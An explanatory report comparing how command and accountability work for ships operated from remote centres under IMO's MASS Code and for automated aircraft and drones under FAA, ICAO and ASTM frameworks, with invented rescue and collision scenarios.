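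Flights abroad have been demonstrations. Kazakhstan's transport minister rode in the aircraft in August. A flight in Hong Kong the same month carried a robot, and the government there expects to finish rules for such aircraft by 2027, according to MixNews' *В Гонконге испытали беспилотное аэротакси* (2026). Africanews' *Japan* (2026) reports that a passenger in Japan flew 380 metres along a runway in November, and that a longer flight over a river carried nobody.

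EHang says the aircraft family has made nearly 100,000 safe flights. Even if none of them had a serious accident, the rate of serious accidents could still be as high as about one in 33,000 flights (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Airliners have a fatal accident only once in several million flights. The record is good evidence that the aircraft usually work, but it can't show that they are as safe as airliners.

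Short flights make the problem easier. An airliner over the ocean may be hours from a runway, while a pilotless two-seat EH216-S on a sightseeing route can land within minutes. This helps explain why regulators approved the EH216-S but still require two pilots in an airliner.

The aircraft flies a route programmed in advance, and Hanoi's plan for trials includes an operations centre to run the flights. EHang's announcement about Kazakhstan gives no details of what a supervisor on the ground could order or what the minister could have done from the seat, and a regulator needs to know both. A supervisor who can only watch cannot replace a pilot, and one who can divert the aircraft needs a reliable link to it and a current list of safe landing sites.

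In the United States, Boeing-owned Wisk has been developing a four-seat air taxi that would also fly itself, with supervisors on the ground. The aircraft needs its own certification from the FAA, regardless of what China has approved.

Passengers need at least a way to talk to the supervisor, so that someone with chest pains can get help without waiting for a sensor to detect the problem. A button that lands the aircraft immediately is riskier, because a frightened passenger might press it over a river or a busy road. The button should instead send the aircraft to the nearest site already recorded as clear in its software. It should also work when the link to the supervisor fails, since a passenger may be most frightened when the supervisor stops answering.

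## Who commands a ship that is run from shore

Every merchant ship has a master, who commands the crew, decides whether it is safe to sail and is responsible for the ship day and night. IMO has kept this role for ships run from shore, but the master no longer has to be on board. Its code covers where the master may be and how many masters a ship may have at once. IMO has not yet decided how many ships one master may command.

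### Why command belonged on the bridge

For most of maritime history, nobody ashore could know what was happening on a ship at sea, so the person in charge had to be on it. Shipping Australia's *Inside the MASS Code* describes people who felt the ship, responded to its alarms and carried responsibility for it, all in the same place. A master could see whether the crew were exhausted and send someone to check a strange noise.

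The ISM Code, which contains shipping's safety management rules, gives the master overriding authority over decisions about safety and pollution. If a customer wants the cargo by Friday and the master thinks a storm makes that too dangerous, the master can wait, and the company should not overrule the decision. One reason for this authority was that the master, being aboard, had the best information. That reason is weaker when the master works ashore, because a manager in the next office can look at the same screens.

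The STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, also requires the officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a "directly associated location" such as the nearby chartroom. IMO now lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as such a location (II/14.1.3), even though the centre may be on another continent. One delegation objected that there was too little experience with centres to decide this, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The working group kept the provision, but flag states do not have to use it.

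### Where the master has to be

Under the IMO's MASS Code, every ship should have a human master in every mode of operation, with the means to intervene when necessary (II/8.7.3). Software therefore cannot be the master, even on a ship that navigates itself. The master is responsible for safe operation at all times and may be on board or at a centre, but should be on board if anyone else is (II/14.2.1.10 to 12).

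The rule requires the master to be on board whenever anyone else is, so the master is the last person who can move ashore. The partners in the Norwegian project plan to move the master ashore after the navigator, which fits the rule only if nobody else stays on board. If Norway applied the rule to Marit, the electric cargo ship that still carries two people, the master would have to be on board too.

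"Persons" is also broader than "crew". It includes a harbour pilot, or a technician who boards an anchored ship for an hour to repair a radar, and the Code makes no exception for either. A flag state could reasonably decide that a short repair at anchor does not require a master on board, but it should state this in the ship's approval so that the centre does not have to guess.

A ship may have several masters during one voyage, but only one at a time (II/14.2.1.13 and 14), so masters at a centre may work in shifts. A captain at sea is in command around the clock and sleeps while another officer keeps watch, whereas with shifts the person in command would always be awake. Shifts would also create many more changes of command. With eight-hour shifts, a two-week voyage would have 41, and the incoming master could miss something at each one.

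The company's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority (II/11.2.3.5). This may take more effort ashore, because a manager who disagrees with the master can walk over to the console. A company could protect the master by requiring managers to put any request in writing and ensuring that nobody else at the centre can block the master's orders to the ship.

### One master, several ships

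IMO's safety committee agreed in April 2022 to set up a joint working group with the legal and facilitation committees, according to IACS (2026), the association of ship classification societies. A year later, the group supported in principle allowing one master to be responsible for several ships at once. *New Roadmap from IMO for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists this among the group's principles but notes that the conditions needed further discussion. The other principles it lists, such as having only one master at a time, are now in the Code.

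The discussion of the conditions did not follow. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* records that the joint group still had the master's role and responsibilities on its agenda for a later session. In March 2025, Germany circulated a draft submission through the EU, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). The draft lists the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the international federations of shipmasters and transport workers, and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, as co-sponsors. The sponsors pointed out that IMO had not discussed the conditions in detail or put any provision on the subject in the draft Code. They suggested keeping the existing manning principles for now and studying the idea during the trial period after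 adoption.

The two federations represent people whose jobs are at stake, so they have an interest in delay. But four governments are named alongside them, and the draft proposed postponing the decision rather than banning the arrangement. The question was still open in February 2026, when *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (Faivre, 2026) again listed responsibility for several ships as possible "under certain conditions".

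The adopted Code neither permits nor forbids one master commanding several ships. Its one-master rule limits only the number of masters per ship. IMO also wants masters to receive alerts at all times (II/13.3.9), which would be hard for a master with ten ships. IMO reports that in May 2026 its safety committee decided the Code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage". It is therefore unclear how much a master with several ships could leave to deputies.

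There is a good argument for letting one captain command several ships from shore. Captains already leave routine navigation to their officers for much of the day, and four captains watching four ships in calm, open water have little to do. The argument against it is that a captain asleep on board can reach the bridge within minutes and has no other ship to deal with. In *MASS*, a Nautical Institute article written while IMO was drafting the Code, Elsayed calls for adequate crewing as a precaution.

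Suppose one master commands four ships, each with its own watch officer at the centre. At 02:00 a fire breaks out on one, and under the Code's alarm provision the master becomes one of that ship's dedicated operators. At 02:10 another ship loses its steering near rocks. The master could divide their attention between the two, but would then not be dedicated to either. The second ship's watch officer knows the situation best and could act alone, but may not have the authority to accept a salvage company's terms. A reserve master could take command, but might need several minutes to understand what was happening.

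The best solution is for the reserve master to take command of the other three ships as soon as the fire alarm sounds, while those ships are still safe. A centre where one master commands several ships therefore needs a second master on duty, which reduces the savings. If a conventional ship employs two captains who take turns at sea, four ships employ eight. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people if each works 1,700 hours a year, so a duty master and a reserve would require about ten, more than the four ships employ now. The centre would need about as many masters as conventional ships do if it ran five ships, and about half as many if it ran ten.

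A centre could save money sooner by using a watch officer as the reserve, if that officer is qualified to command. Somebody else would then have to take over the officer's watch during an emergency.

### What the flag state has to guarantee

Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires each state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships that fly its flag. The flag state must also make sure that a master and officers with appropriate qualifications are in charge of each ship.

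Leite Neves da Luz, a legal scholar at Dalhousie University in Canada, argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that this does not rule out a master ashore. The convention was written with conventional ships in mind, but it does not make the bridge the legal source of command. Command depends on whether someone qualified has effective control. Leite Neves da Luz sees the main danger as a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for a ship without the information, time, authority or technical means to command it.

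A company might name one master for ten ships but provide a console that can display only two at a time. Each ship would formally have a qualified master, but the flag state could still be in breach of article 94, because at any moment the master would be unable to see what was happening on eight of the ships.

This is one scholar's interpretation, not a court ruling, but it gives flag states practical checks to make. They can ask a master to explain what the software is doing, time how long an override takes, and see whether everyone at the centre agrees on who is in charge. Following the Code does not prove that a state has met its treaty duties, because the Code is non-mandatory, but Leite Neves da Luz regards it as a common framework for judging whether command from shore is real.

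IMO reports that one state told the committee in May that it had the right to regulate the entry of automated ships. A master ashore may therefore need a coastal state's permission to enter its waters, as well as the flag state's approval, and the two states may disagree about remote command.

### A rescue with nobody on board

Article 98 of UNCLOS requires each state to make the masters of its ships help people in danger at sea. When masters learn that someone is in distress, they must go to the rescue as fast as possible, if this can reasonably be expected of them. In chapter 21 of the Code, IMO applies this duty to a master who may be hundreds of kilometres from the ship.

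The invented example below follows an uncrewed cargo ship with a top speed of 12 knots.

| Time | What happens | Related provision in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | A sinking fishing boat calls for help by radio. The ship's receiver passes the call to the centre | Operators should be able to monitor the ship's radio and speak through it |
| 3 minutes | The master tells the rescue coordination centre that the ship is 9 nautical miles (17 km) away with nobody on board, then approves a new route | The ship and the centre should have a rescue plan written for that ship |
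| 48 minutes | The ship arrives and a thermal camera finds four people in a life raft. Operators stop the ship upwind, so that its hull shelters the raft | Operators should have enough information to carry out their role |
| 60 minutes | An operator lowers a recovery basket, the people climb in, and a winch lifts them on board | Rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew |
| 70 minutes | An operator unlocks a heated room with water, blankets, a first-aid kit and a video link | Survivors should get information, a way to talk to the centre and access to safety arrangements |
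| 4 hours | A lifeboat collects the survivors and takes them to port | The ship should accommodate them safely until they can reach a place of safety |

Getting people out of the water is the hardest part. A cargo ship's deck may be several metres above the sea, and someone who has spent an hour in cold water may be unable to hold a rope or climb into a basket. A crew could go down and help, but IMO does not specify how an uncrewed ship should lift an unconscious person or how many survivors it should have room for. The master therefore has to tell the coordination centre at once that the ship is uncrewed, so that the centre also sends a helicopter or lifeboat. Even if the ship cannot lift anyone, it can shelter the raft, light the water and relay radio messages.

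Some of the Code's other provisions could get in the way of a rescue. The ship's security plan should keep unauthorised people out, but survivors need an unlocked door. The engine room may have a fire-extinguishing system that would suffocate anyone who went in for warmth. The distress call may come from outside the ship's approved operating area. Leaving that area would normally trigger a fallback state such as anchoring, but the ship should not anchor while people are drowning 2 miles beyond the boundary. The rescue plan therefore needs to specify when the master may take the ship outside its envelope.

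The rule on the master's location causes a further conflict. Once the four survivors are aboard, they count as persons on board, so a literal reading would require the master to be there too. IMO cannot have intended this, since chapter 21 provides for survivors to talk to the centre, but the text contains no exception.

The phrase "reasonably be expected" could also let an owner leave out recovery equipment to save money and then argue that nobody could expect the ship to pick people up. Chapter 21 makes this harder by calling for a rescue plan. A flag state can waive the chapter, but it would still be bound by article 98, because a non-mandatory code cannot cancel a treaty obligation.

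A rescue also keeps the master busy for hours. In the example, a master with three other ships would have to hand them over within minutes of the distress call.

### How a centre gets approval

A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates (II/5.3.1), because surveyors have to test whether the centre and that ship work together. The flag state, or a classification society acting for it, issues the certificate. An attached record lists any restrictions on the centre and describes the data connection that the flag state has accepted. Surveyors test the centre thoroughly at first, inspect it every year, and return after major changes, such as a software update that could affect compatibility with the ship.

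The company that manages the ship normally extends its safety management system to the centre. A separate "remote operation management company" can instead run the centre under its own system if the flag state agrees (II/11.3). Such a centre operating ten ships would involve at least the following documents, in addition to the ships' ordinary certificates.

| Document | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
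| MASS Safety Certificate | One ship | 10 |
| MASS ROC Certificate | The centre's operation of one ship | 10 |
| Minimum safe manning document for the centre | The staff the centre needs for one ship | 10 |
| MASS ROC Master Plan | Watchkeeping and other tasks across the fleet | 1 |
| Document of Compliance | The remote operation management company | 1 |
| ROC Management Certificate | Safety management at the centre | 1 |

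That makes 33. A backup centre for all ten ships would add 22 more, since it would need everything except the ships' own certificates and the company's Document of Compliance. This extra work could discourage owners from arranging a backup, although a fleet is much safer with one.

A separate management company may have more expertise than a small shipowner, but it complicates the master's position. The master might work for the management company, while the shipping company's safety system protects the master's overriding authority. If the contract between the companies penalised late arrivals, the master's employer would lose money when the master delayed the ship to wait for better weather. IMO wants the shipping company to document its relationship with the centre and the responsibilities of each, but a flag state should also read the contract.

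Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those the STCW Convention requires of seafarers, plus training in remote operation. They also need to become familiar with each ship assigned to them and take part in its drills. A flag state may count experience at a centre as sea service when an officer renews a certificate (II/14.5.1). This makes shore careers practical, but a master could eventually command a ship in a gale after many years ashore. The rule does not help newcomers, who still need time at sea for their first certificate and will find fewer places to get it if crews shrink.

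IMO plans to issue guidance during the trial period and mandatory training standards later. It has left remote operators' labour and social conditions to the International Labour Organization, according to the draft published by the Council of the European Union. In May 2026, the Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers who have to find other work, especially those from developing countries.

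Certifying ten similar ships involves a lot of repetition. The hazard database that Neurohr and colleagues proposed in 2025 could reduce it, especially for countries with few specialists of their own. But people might copy an old list instead of looking for new hazards, and a ship that was safe with a certain centre in open water might have different problems in a river. Companies also may not want to share their failures with competitors.

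### A centre in another country

A ship might fly the flag of Panama, be run from a centre in Norway and sail in Singapore's waters. IMO asks for a "suitable location" for the centre, and the certificate forms have a space for its address. But the Code does not require the centre to be in the flag state or in a country that has an agreement with that state.

This makes article 94 harder to fulfil. Panama has jurisdiction over the ship and its master, but the master is in an office where Norwegian law applies. Panama can refuse to certify the centre or withdraw its certificate, but it cannot send inspectors into the building against Norway's wishes or force staff there to answer questions after an accident. A Norwegian court could also order the centre to close while its ships were at sea.

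It is also unclear whether article 94 covers remote operators other than the master. The convention gives a flag state jurisdiction over the "master, officers and crew", but it was written before there was reason to consider people who operate a ship from an office. The Code defines remote operators separately from onboard crew. A flag state should therefore reach an agreement with the host country before it approves a foreign centre. The agreement should guarantee inspections, access to staff and records, and time to transfer the ships before the centre is closed.

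If ships with different flags share a centre, one government may discover a safety problem there without the others learning of it. When a flag state withdraws a centre's certificate for one ship, it should review its other certificates for that centre (II/5.6.2), but IMO does not ask it to warn other flag states. If Panama found that the centre's backup power did not work, a ship under the Liberian flag could continue to rely on the centre. Requiring flag states to notify every government that has certified the centre would solve this problem with little effort.

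### The timetable to 2032

The safety committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. IMO (2026) expects to start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, an "experience-building phase" is meant to show how well the non-mandatory Code works.

The committee agreed in May to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea three stages modelled on IMO's approach to ballast water. One Sea, an industry association, had asked for strict deadlines. Another view was that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

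The committee passed the question to its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, the committee has not decided anything. Under draft instructions, its working group would design the framework, a reporting template and a data repository, and prepare requests for the specialist sub-committees that will review the Code. The repository could also hold the kind of hazard information that Neurohr and colleagues want to share.

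If the committee agrees on a framework in December, governments may have little more than a year to collect evidence before work on the mandatory version begins. In May, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that the 2032 target was ambitious but kept it, and said it might have to reconsider later. There are also few ships to collect evidence from. Japan's current trials, for example, involve four vessels and two centres.

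With so few ships, counting accident-free voyages would reveal little. Leite Neves da Luz recommends deliberately testing difficult situations, including rescues, poor connections, attempts to override software under time pressure, and alerts from several ships at once. Near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages. The tests should include exercises in which two ships need the same master at once, so that IMO has some evidence when it discusses the conditions it put off in 2023.

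## Who commands an aircraft that is supervised from the ground

A ship run from shore still has a master, even if the master never goes on board. The equivalent on an aircraft is the pilot in command, and international rules require one for large remotely piloted aircraft. However, the FAA has proposed removing the role for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight and giving final authority to a manager at the company that flies the drones.

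### The pilot's power to break the rules

Under section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. If an emergency in flight requires immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as necessary to deal with it. For example, a pilot with smoke in the cockpit can descend without waiting for a clearance. The FAA may ask for a written report afterwards.

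*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper from the standards organisation ASTM, points out that only the pilot, not the company that operates the aircraft, may decide to depart from the rules during an emergency. The company has "operational control", the authority to start, conduct and end flights, which it exercises through its procedures, training and staff. On an airliner, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives the pilot authority "without limitation" over the rest of the crew during the flight.

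### What an airline dispatcher can order

Scheduled US airline flights must also have an FAA-certificated dispatcher on the ground. Under section 121.533, the dispatcher and the pilot in command are jointly responsible for planning the flight, delaying it and releasing it for departure. Either can therefore keep it at the gate, but their powers differ after take-off.

| Situation in flight | What the dispatcher can do | What the pilot in command decides |
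|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Follow the flight and send safety information, such as a storm warning | How to fly the aircraft and whether to ask controllers for another route |
| The dispatcher thinks the flight cannot safely reach its destination | Cancel the flight or release it to another airport | Whether anything would be safer than continuing. If so, the pilot has to stop heading for that destination |
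| An emergency needs an immediate decision | Tell the pilot, ask what the pilot has decided and record the answer | What to do, including which rules to break |
| The same, but the dispatcher cannot reach the pilot | Declare an emergency and take any action that seems necessary | Everything on board, without help from the dispatcher |

Under the second row, the dispatcher has a conditional veto. If hail is approaching Denver and the dispatcher concludes that a flight from Chicago cannot land there safely, a pilot who disagrees may continue towards Denver only if they believe that nothing else would be safer, perhaps because the fuel would not last to another airport. The flight then counts as an emergency. The dispatcher can suggest Colorado Springs, but cannot choose the runway, order a descent or relieve the pilot of command. The "any action" in the last row mostly means telephone calls,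 because a dispatcher cannot steer the aircraft.

Ground staff can also press a crew to make a less safe choice. In January 2000, the horizontal stabiliser of an Alaska Airlines jet jammed on a flight to San Francisco. The NTSB found that the airline's dispatch staff appeared to have tried to influence the crew to continue to San Francisco instead of diverting to Los Angeles. The captain chose Los Angeles, but the aircraft crashed into the Pacific on the way, killing all 88 people on board. A worn part in the tail caused the crash, not the dispatchers. Still, the board asked the FAA to tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

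In 2024 the US Congress banned dispatchers from working outside their airline's dispatch centre unless an emergency puts it out of action. The FAA's proposed rule, *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), would require airlines to report any alternative site within 24 hours and get approval to use it for more than 14 days. The ban is a precaution. A few airlines had let dispatchers work from home during the pandemic, and the FAA reports no accidents associated with this.

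Charter flights do not need a certificated dispatcher. Under section 121.537 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the airline's director of operations shares responsibility with the pilot for starting, continuing, diverting and ending the flight. The director must also ensure that somebody monitors the flight, and may delegate the work but not the responsibility. The pilot still commands the aircraft in flight. The FAA's drone proposal has a manager with a similar role, but no pilot.

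### Remote pilots on international flights

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, an aircraft flying without a pilot needs special permission from each foreign country it flies over. ICAO applies this rule to remotely piloted aircraft too, but its framework otherwise keeps the traditional chain of command and moves it to the ground. The operating company designates a remote pilot in command, who needs a remote pilot licence and is responsible for conducting the flight safely. This pilot works at a remote pilot station, ICAO's term for the equipment used to fly the aircraft remotely.

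ICAO's general rules of the air give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, whether or not that pilot is handling the controls. They also let the pilot depart from the rules when this is absolutely necessary for safety.

An aircraft may use several stations during one flight, but only one should control it at a time. Control can change hands without a change of command. A pilot in Ireland who takes a meal break can remain in command while a colleague takes the controls. If a station in Canada takes over halfway across the Atlantic, however, the Canadian crew will probably need its own commander. Both centres should then record the minute at which command passes, because otherwise each might wait for the other to order a diversion.

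The detailed operating rules are in Annex 6 Part IV. They were due to apply from November 2026, but the technical commission has recommended postponing them to 2030, a decision that belongs to ICAO's Council. A company planning an international flight should therefore check the date with its own regulator.

### From a pilot to a company

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under a rule called Part 107, which makes a remote pilot in command responsible for each flight. According to DroneLife, this applied even to people flying for an employer, so a waiver for a whole company had to be in one person's name.

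Part 108 would end this arrangement for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and received more than a million comments. AVweb reports that the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July 2026, and that the legal deadline for publishing it is 7 December. The FAA had not published the rule by 6 December, so the final version may differ from the proposal described here. But when the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked only about right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible to each other, so it showed no sign of rethinking who should be in command.

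DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous. The industry relies on technology for safety, partly because a drone has nobody on board to take control. The FAA would therefore hold the operating company responsible for safety and compliance. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), calls this a "corporate responsibility model".

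Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, each company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be the "final authority" over "all unmanned aircraft". Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the proposed wording, which closely follows section 91.3, the rule that gives a pilot in command final authority over one aircraft. The FAA would thus put one person in charge of a whole fleet, while IMO has put off deciding whether one master may command several ships.

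Flight coordinators would oversee individual drones and intervene if necessary. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for larger or riskier operations. According to the agricultural aviation association NAAA, permit holders and certificate holders would both need a supervisor and a coordinator. An FAA fact sheet lists the two positions under a heading about certified operators, so it is less clear whether permit holders would have to fill them.

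### What coordinators would need and what they could do

Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot's certificate. A supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise. A coordinator would need the company's authorisation, training in the relevant knowledge and skills, and five hours of supervised flight experience.

The Transportation Trades Department's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), a submission from an alliance of 39 unions, argues that five hours is too few. It points out that commercial operations with crewed aircraft require at least 25, and objects that drone staff could do all their hours in training flights. The unions represent pilots, whose jobs these drones may affect, but they are right that training never fully reproduces real work. But the number of hours matters less than what happens in them. Someone could watch 25 hours of perfect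 deliveries without ever dealing with a fault, while an instructor using a simulator can introduce one in the first five minutes.

The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. Section 108.210(b) would prohibit a company from assigning anyone more drones than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). Including emergencies could make this a strict limit, since a coordinator who can easily watch 50 drones may be unable to help three at once. The proposal also limits the size of an operation. A delivery company with a permit could fly up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) each, and would need a certificate for more.

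A coordinator would have narrower powers than a traditional pilot. According to DLA Piper's (2025) later summary of the public comments, coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation, such as an order to return to base, but could not steer by hand. Several operators objected that this removes a safeguard and would stop companies whose skilled pilots fly the drones directly from operating. Little would change for a delivery service like Wing's, whose pilots already have no joystick. The objection is stronger for a company that inspects bridges, because its pilots may need to steer around an unmapped cable.

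Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command may break a rule when an emergency requires immediate action (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). Part 108 would have no such pilot, so this power cannot carry over unchanged. If a medical helicopter appears ahead of a drone flying just below its maximum permitted height, and the safest escape is to climb, either a person must be allowed to order the climb or the software must be allowed to make it.

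ASTM suggests that the company could write such responses into its procedures in advance and have the regulator approve them, so that the climb would no longer break any rule. This suits fast emergencies that somebody has foreseen. For others, the final rule should name the coordinator, because finding a supervisor first will usually take too long.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

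A pilot in command traditionally has three things that ASTM's paper defines separately:

- **Authority** is the power to give orders or make decisions.
- **Responsibility** is the duty to carry an assigned task through to a successful end.
- **Accountability** is the obligation to answer for what happened.

Suppose a delivery drone meets strong gusts, and its software picks a car park and lands there. The software has the authority to choose the place and, in ASTM's sense, the responsibility for landing. But it cannot answer to anyone if the car park turns out to belong to a school. ASTM concludes that only a person or an organisation can be accountable. The logical choice is the operating company, because it buys, configures and maintains the software. ASTM compares the company to an airline, which remains accountable for an engine repair done by an outside workshop.

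The comparison with an airline is useful but makes the drone company's position look stronger than it is. An airline can check a repaired engine against a manual, whereas a drone company cannot easily check how software it has bought will react to a situation nobody has tested. ASTM recognises this difficulty and wants companies to have some insight into how the software reaches decisions, and to be able to configure it to follow their own procedures. A company that could only switch the software on or off would be accountable for decisions it could not influence.

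ASTM also separates control from command. Software could do everything the pilot at the controls does today while a person remains in command, and the paper cites the European regulator's position that "a human is always in command". The paper leaves open whether a company could ever exercise command just by configuring the software beforehand.

In *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, NASA researchers studied software that keeps aircraft apart without a pilot or controller. Lacher and colleagues (2025) similarly expect accountability for this task to shift towards the operating company. The paper doesn't independently support ASTM's view, because Andrew Lacher and Anna Dietrich contributed to both papers. The ASTM contributors also included people from Wisk and the drone company Wing, which both have an interest in rules that suit automated aircraft.

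Lacher and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit accountability. A drone company is explicitly accountable to the regulator if a law or permit sets out its duties and gives the regulator power to enforce them. A supplier of traffic data would answer to the drone company, and probably also to the regulator if the supplier needs official approval. A software developer may be only implicitly accountable to its customers, based on custom and expectation, unless the regulator has certified its product.

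Some of this is vague, but Lacher and colleagues argue that aviation already tolerates vagueness because it has good ways of finding out what went wrong and correcting it. Companies run safety management systems to look for hazards and track whether their remedies work. They also try to maintain a "just culture", which puts learning ahead of punishment.

This argument does not carry over fully to Part 108. The FAA fact sheet lists a safety management system among the requirements for a certificate, but not for a permit, so a delivery company with a permit could fly 100 drones without one. The methods also developed around human decisions. Investigators can ask a pilot why they turned left, but they need the right records to learn why software did. A permit holder with 100 drones should have to keep those records and review its incidents, even if a full safety management system would be too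 much for a small firm.

### Who can refuse a flight

The argument for holding the company responsible is strong. A Wing pilot does not plan the routes, write the software or decide how many drones to watch. If a software update makes drones descend too early, the pilot can pause the flights but cannot correct the update. Punishing the pilot would leave the defect in place, whereas a company that risks losing its permit has a reason to fix it. A company can also spot a pattern across thousands of flights that no single pilot would notice.

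Some of the opposition comes from people whose jobs are not at stake. DroneUp, a drone company that might be expected to welcome cheaper staffing, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and calls the term "flight coordinator" ambiguous. In Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, a former airline dispatcher also asks the FAA to clarify who is accountable for operational decisions.

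Under Part 108, the supervisor would be the identifiable person in charge at a company. But the supervisor may be asleep at home while the coordinator watches the drones, so the coordinator may lack the authority to act on a danger they see.

On a Friday evening with gusts just under the limit and 40 dinners waiting, a drone delivery coordinator might think the flights should stop while a manager wants to finish the orders first. Under Part 107, a remote pilot in command has the final say and can ground the drones. The pilot also has a certificate that the FAA can suspend, which gives them a reason to refuse that the employer cannot take away. A coordinator with no certificate faces no such penalty for going along with the manager, but could lose their job by refusing.

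A pilot's power to refuse a flight is also limited. Someone responsible for 50 drones cannot judge every departure, so in practice refusing means pausing the whole service. In the Oregon State simulator study, some pilots were slow to notice that the weather required a pause. A pilot in command can use this power only if the display shows them the problem.

The FAA could keep the company responsible for its flights and still protect the person watching them. Any coordinator should be able to stop the flights they oversee, but only the supervisor or a named deputy should be able to restart them, and the reason should be recorded. The company should also log who holds final authority at any time, since a supervisor cannot always be on duty. As a fallback, DroneUp asks to rename coordinators "Remote Operational Control Specialists" and train them more thoroughly. The training would help them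 recognise danger, but the new title would not make it easier to refuse a manager.

### Why ships keep a master

The rules for aircraft and ships differ less than the contrast between Part 108 and the MASS Code suggests.

| Craft | Who has final authority | Where that person works | Personal licence or certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliner | Pilot in command | On board | Required |
| Large remotely piloted aircraft under ICAO's framework | Remote pilot in command | At a remote pilot station | Required |
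| Small US drone under Part 107 | Remote pilot in command | On the ground | Required |
| US drone under the Part 108 proposal | Operations supervisor | On the ground | Not required |
| Automated cargo ship under the MASS Code | Master | On board or ashore | Required |

Only Part 108 breaks with the tradition of having a qualified commander for each craft. Much of the reason is that IMO is bound by treaty to require a qualified master for each ship, whereas Part 108 is a national rule for low-altitude flights, which gives the FAA more freedom. ICAO, like IMO, keeps a commander for international flights.

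Commanding a cargo ship also involves different work from commanding a delivery drone. A ship may be at sea for weeks, and its master may have to rescue people, negotiate with a salvage company or refuse to sail into a storm. These decisions take judgement, and the master usually has time to make them. A delivery drone flies for minutes, and its software often has to respond to a problem before anyone on the ground has understood it, so a commander for each flight would have little left to decide.

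Tradition probably matters as well. Britain's qualification scheme for remote operators provides for a master ashore, even though many remotely operated vessels are small survey boats with nobody on board. If size and risk were the only factors, regulators might have given those boats a company supervisor too.

The case for doing without a pilot in command gets weaker as drones get heavier. Part 108 would allow some drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), 120 times the weight of Wing's smaller model. A drone that heavy could destroy a house, and its flight might last long enough for a person to make useful decisions. The Transportation Trades Department wants the FAA to keep drones heavier than 55 pounds away from people on the ground until it has enough safety data. The FAA could also require a certificated pilot in command above a certain weight and leave company supervisors in charge of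 small delivery drones.

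## Who answers for an accident

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things: whose job it was to prevent the accident, who must explain it, who pays for it, and whom a court can punish. A company supervisor or a master ashore can have final authority over a craft without having to pay for the damage or appear in court after a crash.

### One collision, four answers

In this invented example, an 80-metre cargo ship with nobody on board is travelling at 12 knots in English waters. It flies the flag of Panama, and an operator in Norway is watching it. A fishing boat ahead has stopped to haul its nets, but the ship's software, trained on recordings of past traffic, predicts the boat will move out of the way. The software raises an alert 40 seconds before impact and advises holding course. The operator studies the display and accepts the advice 8 seconds before impact. The ship hits the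 boat and kills one of its crew.

Suppose the ship needed 30 seconds to turn clear. The operator then had 10 seconds in which a different decision would have saved the boat, but operators tend to need at least 20 seconds to take over. The operator's acceptance of the advice will stand out in the log, but by then the ship was 49 metres away and no order could have prevented the collision.

The master and the operator handling the alert had to prevent the collision, and the company had to give them a workable arrangement for doing so. Leite Neves da Luz calls the master's part operational responsibility and distinguishes it from software developers' accountability and from legal liability. The MASS Code deals with operational responsibility and developers' accountability but leaves liability to other law.

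The company has to explain why one person had so little time, and the developer has to explain why the software expected the boat to move. The operator can explain only what they saw and thought. The shipowner normally pays first, through an insurer, and may then try to recover money from the developer. A court can punish only people and companies, and for a death it usually needs proof of serious fault. Prosecutors would have a weak case against an operator who accepted bad advice when it was already too late to prevent the accident.

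### Changing one fact

| What changes | Whose job it was to prevent the collision | Who has most to explain | Who pays first | Whom a court might punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator rejects the advice at 8 seconds and orders a turn | The master, operator and company, as before | The company and the developer, as before | The owner | Probably nobody for the turn, which came too late to matter |
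| The link fails a minute before impact | Formally the master, but in practice whoever designed the ship's response to a lost link | The designer, the company and the network supplier | The owner, if the ship was at fault | Managers or the company, if they knew the link was bad there |
| The operator is dealing with a fire on another ship | The managers who gave both ships to one person | The company, and the flag state that approved the staffing | The owner | The company or its managers before the operator |

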